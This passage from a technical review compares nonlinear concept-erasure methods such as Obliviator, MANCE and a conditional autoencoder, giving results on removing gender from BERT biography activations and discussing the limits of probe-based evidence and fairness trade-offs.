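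Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, replaces the projection with a series of neural networks. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the activation and functions of the concept. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only under independence. Each iteration has two steps:

1. Train a network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the output dependent on the original activations and, if available, the task labels.
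2. Find functions of the output that covary strongly with the information to be kept but have zero covariance with the concept, and use their values as the input to the next iteration.

The experimenters tested each erased version with several nonlinear classifiers and reported the highest accuracy, which is a stricter test than using one kind of network. Obliviator reduced that accuracy to about the majority-class rate on all three main tasks, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points above that rate.

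Obliviator's erasure lowered task accuracy, at least on the biographies. Simai and colleagues found that when gender accuracy was about 56%, profession accuracy was about 56% if Obliviator had no profession labels and 61% if it had them.

Their own method lost much less profession accuracy. It trains an encoder to produce an erased activation and a decoder to rebuild the original from that activation and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the erased activation only has to contain the remaining information. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus the HSIC between the erased activation and the concept. At the same gender accuracy of about 56%, the method kept profession accuracy at about 74% without using profession labels.

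| Eraser, on BERT biographies | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, no profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The LEOPARD rows come from a different study with its own attackers, so small differences between them and the other rows mean little. The last three rows can be compared with one another.

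Simai and colleagues also prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence together would erase the concept fully while preserving as much other content as possible. They assume that the content to be kept is independent of the concept, and they do not show that training achieves perfect reconstruction or exact independence. The 56% is therefore still an experimental result for the particular classifiers tested.

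### MANCE and the value of a linear first stage

MANCE, the method of Avitan and colleagues, moves activations in small steps that make a neural probe fail. It tries to limit damage by keeping them near places where natural activations occur. It trains a new probe every eight rounds, and in each round it does the following for every activation:

1. Find the nearest neighbours among the original activations and the main directions in which those neighbours vary.
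2. Compute the probe's gradient, the direction that changes its output fastest, and keep only the part that lies along the neighbours' main directions.
3. Shift the activation along the resulting direction by at most a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

MANCE+ applies LEACE first. MANCE++ also removes the two directions of unequal covariance before the rounds begin.

The attacker was a newly trained neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The experimenters measured damage by how well another probe could predict a control property, such as profession when they erased gender. The table shows by how many points, on average, the attacker beat the majority-class rate under two limits on the loss of control accuracy. The brackets show how many of the combinations that stayed within the limit ended within half a point of that rate.

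| Eraser | Loss of at most 1 point | Loss of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (5 of 38) | 18.6 (5 of 39) |
| INLP | 14.1 (7 of 38) | 13.7 (8 of 39) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (13 of 39) | 4.0 (13 of 39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (13 of 35) | 1.8 (24 of 39) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (23 of 38) | 0.7 (29 of 39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (19 of 33) | 0.0 (34 of 38) |

As with LEOPARD, starting with LEACE helped because the later rounds no longer had to remove a strong linear signal. MANCE++'s advantage over Obliviator was largest for gender, where it reached chance in 12 of 13 models with a limit of 5 points, while Obliviator did not reach chance in any. The paper gives inconsistent counts of how many combinations Obliviator kept within the limits, but in both versions it reaches chance in 13 combinations at the 5-point limit.

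The scoring favours methods with many rounds. For each combination, Avitan and colleagues picked the round with the least leakage among those within the limit, using the same test examples they used for the final score. With 2,400 test examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so choosing the best of many rounds can hide a small leak by chance. MANCE and Obliviator both gain this advantage over LEACE, which has only one result to choose from.

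It is also unclear how much the local directions contribute. A version of MANCE++ that followed the full gradient left 10.0 points of leakage at the 5-point limit. That version also dropped the individual cap on each step, so either change could explain the difference.

### What a failed attack can prove

Every residual accuracy above depends on which classifier was used, and a concept could remain in a form that none of the tested classifiers can decode. For example, the concept might determine whether the tenth decimal digit of one entry is odd or even. Anyone who knew this rule could read the concept perfectly, but a neural network trained on a few thousand examples would almost certainly fail to find it, because tiny changes in the entry switch the digit between odd and even.

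Better statistical tests cannot remove this problem entirely. Akbari and colleagues point out that a test of dependence on a finite sample must use only smooth functions. Without this limit, some very complicated function would fit the noise and indicate dependence where none exists. A test with this limit can therefore miss a real but highly irregular dependence.

The risk is practical. In earlier work on kernel erasure, an ordinary neural network recovered what the matching kernel could not. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found a similar gap in a network small enough to analyse fully, which compresses 16 features into 4 numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reporting one feature while still reporting the others. When they let the compression step change, a linear probe's AUROC for the feature fell from 0.867 to 0.511, close to chance, but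 a classifier made of decision trees still reached 0.722.

Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their results, measured with a fixed probe, don't guarantee that the concept is gone. Their test is also fairly easy to pass, since the attacker is a neural network much like the probes that guide the erasure. Using several different attackers, as in the Obliviator experiments, gives better evidence but still not proof.

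Even an eraser that made activations fully independent of the concept must lose task information whenever the task and concept are dependent. Among the earlier six people, two thirds of the women and one third of the men are nurses. If the activations are independent of gender, any classifier that uses only the activations must label the same share s of each group as nurses. It then mislabels at least |2/3 − s| of the women and |1/3 − s| of the men. These error rates sum to at least 1/3 for any s, so at least one of the six people gets the wrong label.

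The error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference in how common the task label is between the groups. Saillenfest and Lemberger credit Zhao and Gordon (2022) with demonstrating this trade-off. In the chest X-rays, a collapsed lung was 77 points more common among patients with a tube, so the two error rates would have to add up to at least 77%.

Current erasers probably lose more than this bound requires. On the biographies, replacing Obliviator with the conditional autoencoder recovered 13 to 18 points of profession accuracy at about the same gender accuracy. Akbari and colleagues also found that erasure lost less in activations from more capable language models. They suggest that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a link in the real world. That may explain much of the measured loss. But the lower bound depends only on how the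 labels are distributed, so a better model cannot remove it.

### Whether the model can use what remains

Undetected residue may not be a problem, because the model may be unable to use it either. The later layers of a trained network compute one fixed function, while an attacker can search through many. If the output of those layers doesn't depend on the residue, the erasure still meets the behavioural standard. The experiments with nonlinear erasers above mostly train new classifiers, so they don't test whether the model's own later layers use the residue.

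A direct test would take pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, erase the concept from both, and run the model's later layers on the results without retraining them. If the erasure covers every token and every path to the output, any difference in the outputs must come from the residue. If the outputs always match, the model does not use the residue on those inputs. Such pairs are easy to build for grammatical number but hard to build for an author's gender. The eraser must also return activations of the original size. Avitan and colleagues note that Obliviator does not guarantee this.

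Adding noise gives less direct evidence. Samanta and colleagues added random noise equal to 10% of the typical size of the compressed activations, and the tree classifier's AUROC fell from 0.722 to 0.502. What remained of the feature was very fragile. If a language model performed normally under noise that stopped a probe from detecting this remainder, the model would be unlikely to rely on it. The noise level matters, since enough noise would hide any signal.

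A model can still have access to a feature when its output for that feature is nearly always zero. In another version of the experiment, Samanta and colleagues kept the compression step fixed, so the suppressed feature was still present but its output was nearly always zero. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815, because the network had kept a useful score below the threshold of its final ReLU. With a smoother output function, suppression made the output about 20 times smaller, but it still ranked inputs almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.851 compared with 0.853.

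Such a test must also include inputs without the feature. When the experimenters took the absolute value of the hidden score instead of restoring the bias, the output grew, but the AUROC was only 0.159 because the output grew mainly for inputs without the feature.

The reply doesn't help with privacy, because an attacker can train any classifier on released activations. It also holds only while the later layers stay fixed, since when Fel and colleagues trained a network with an eraser in place, it learned to use the erased feature again.
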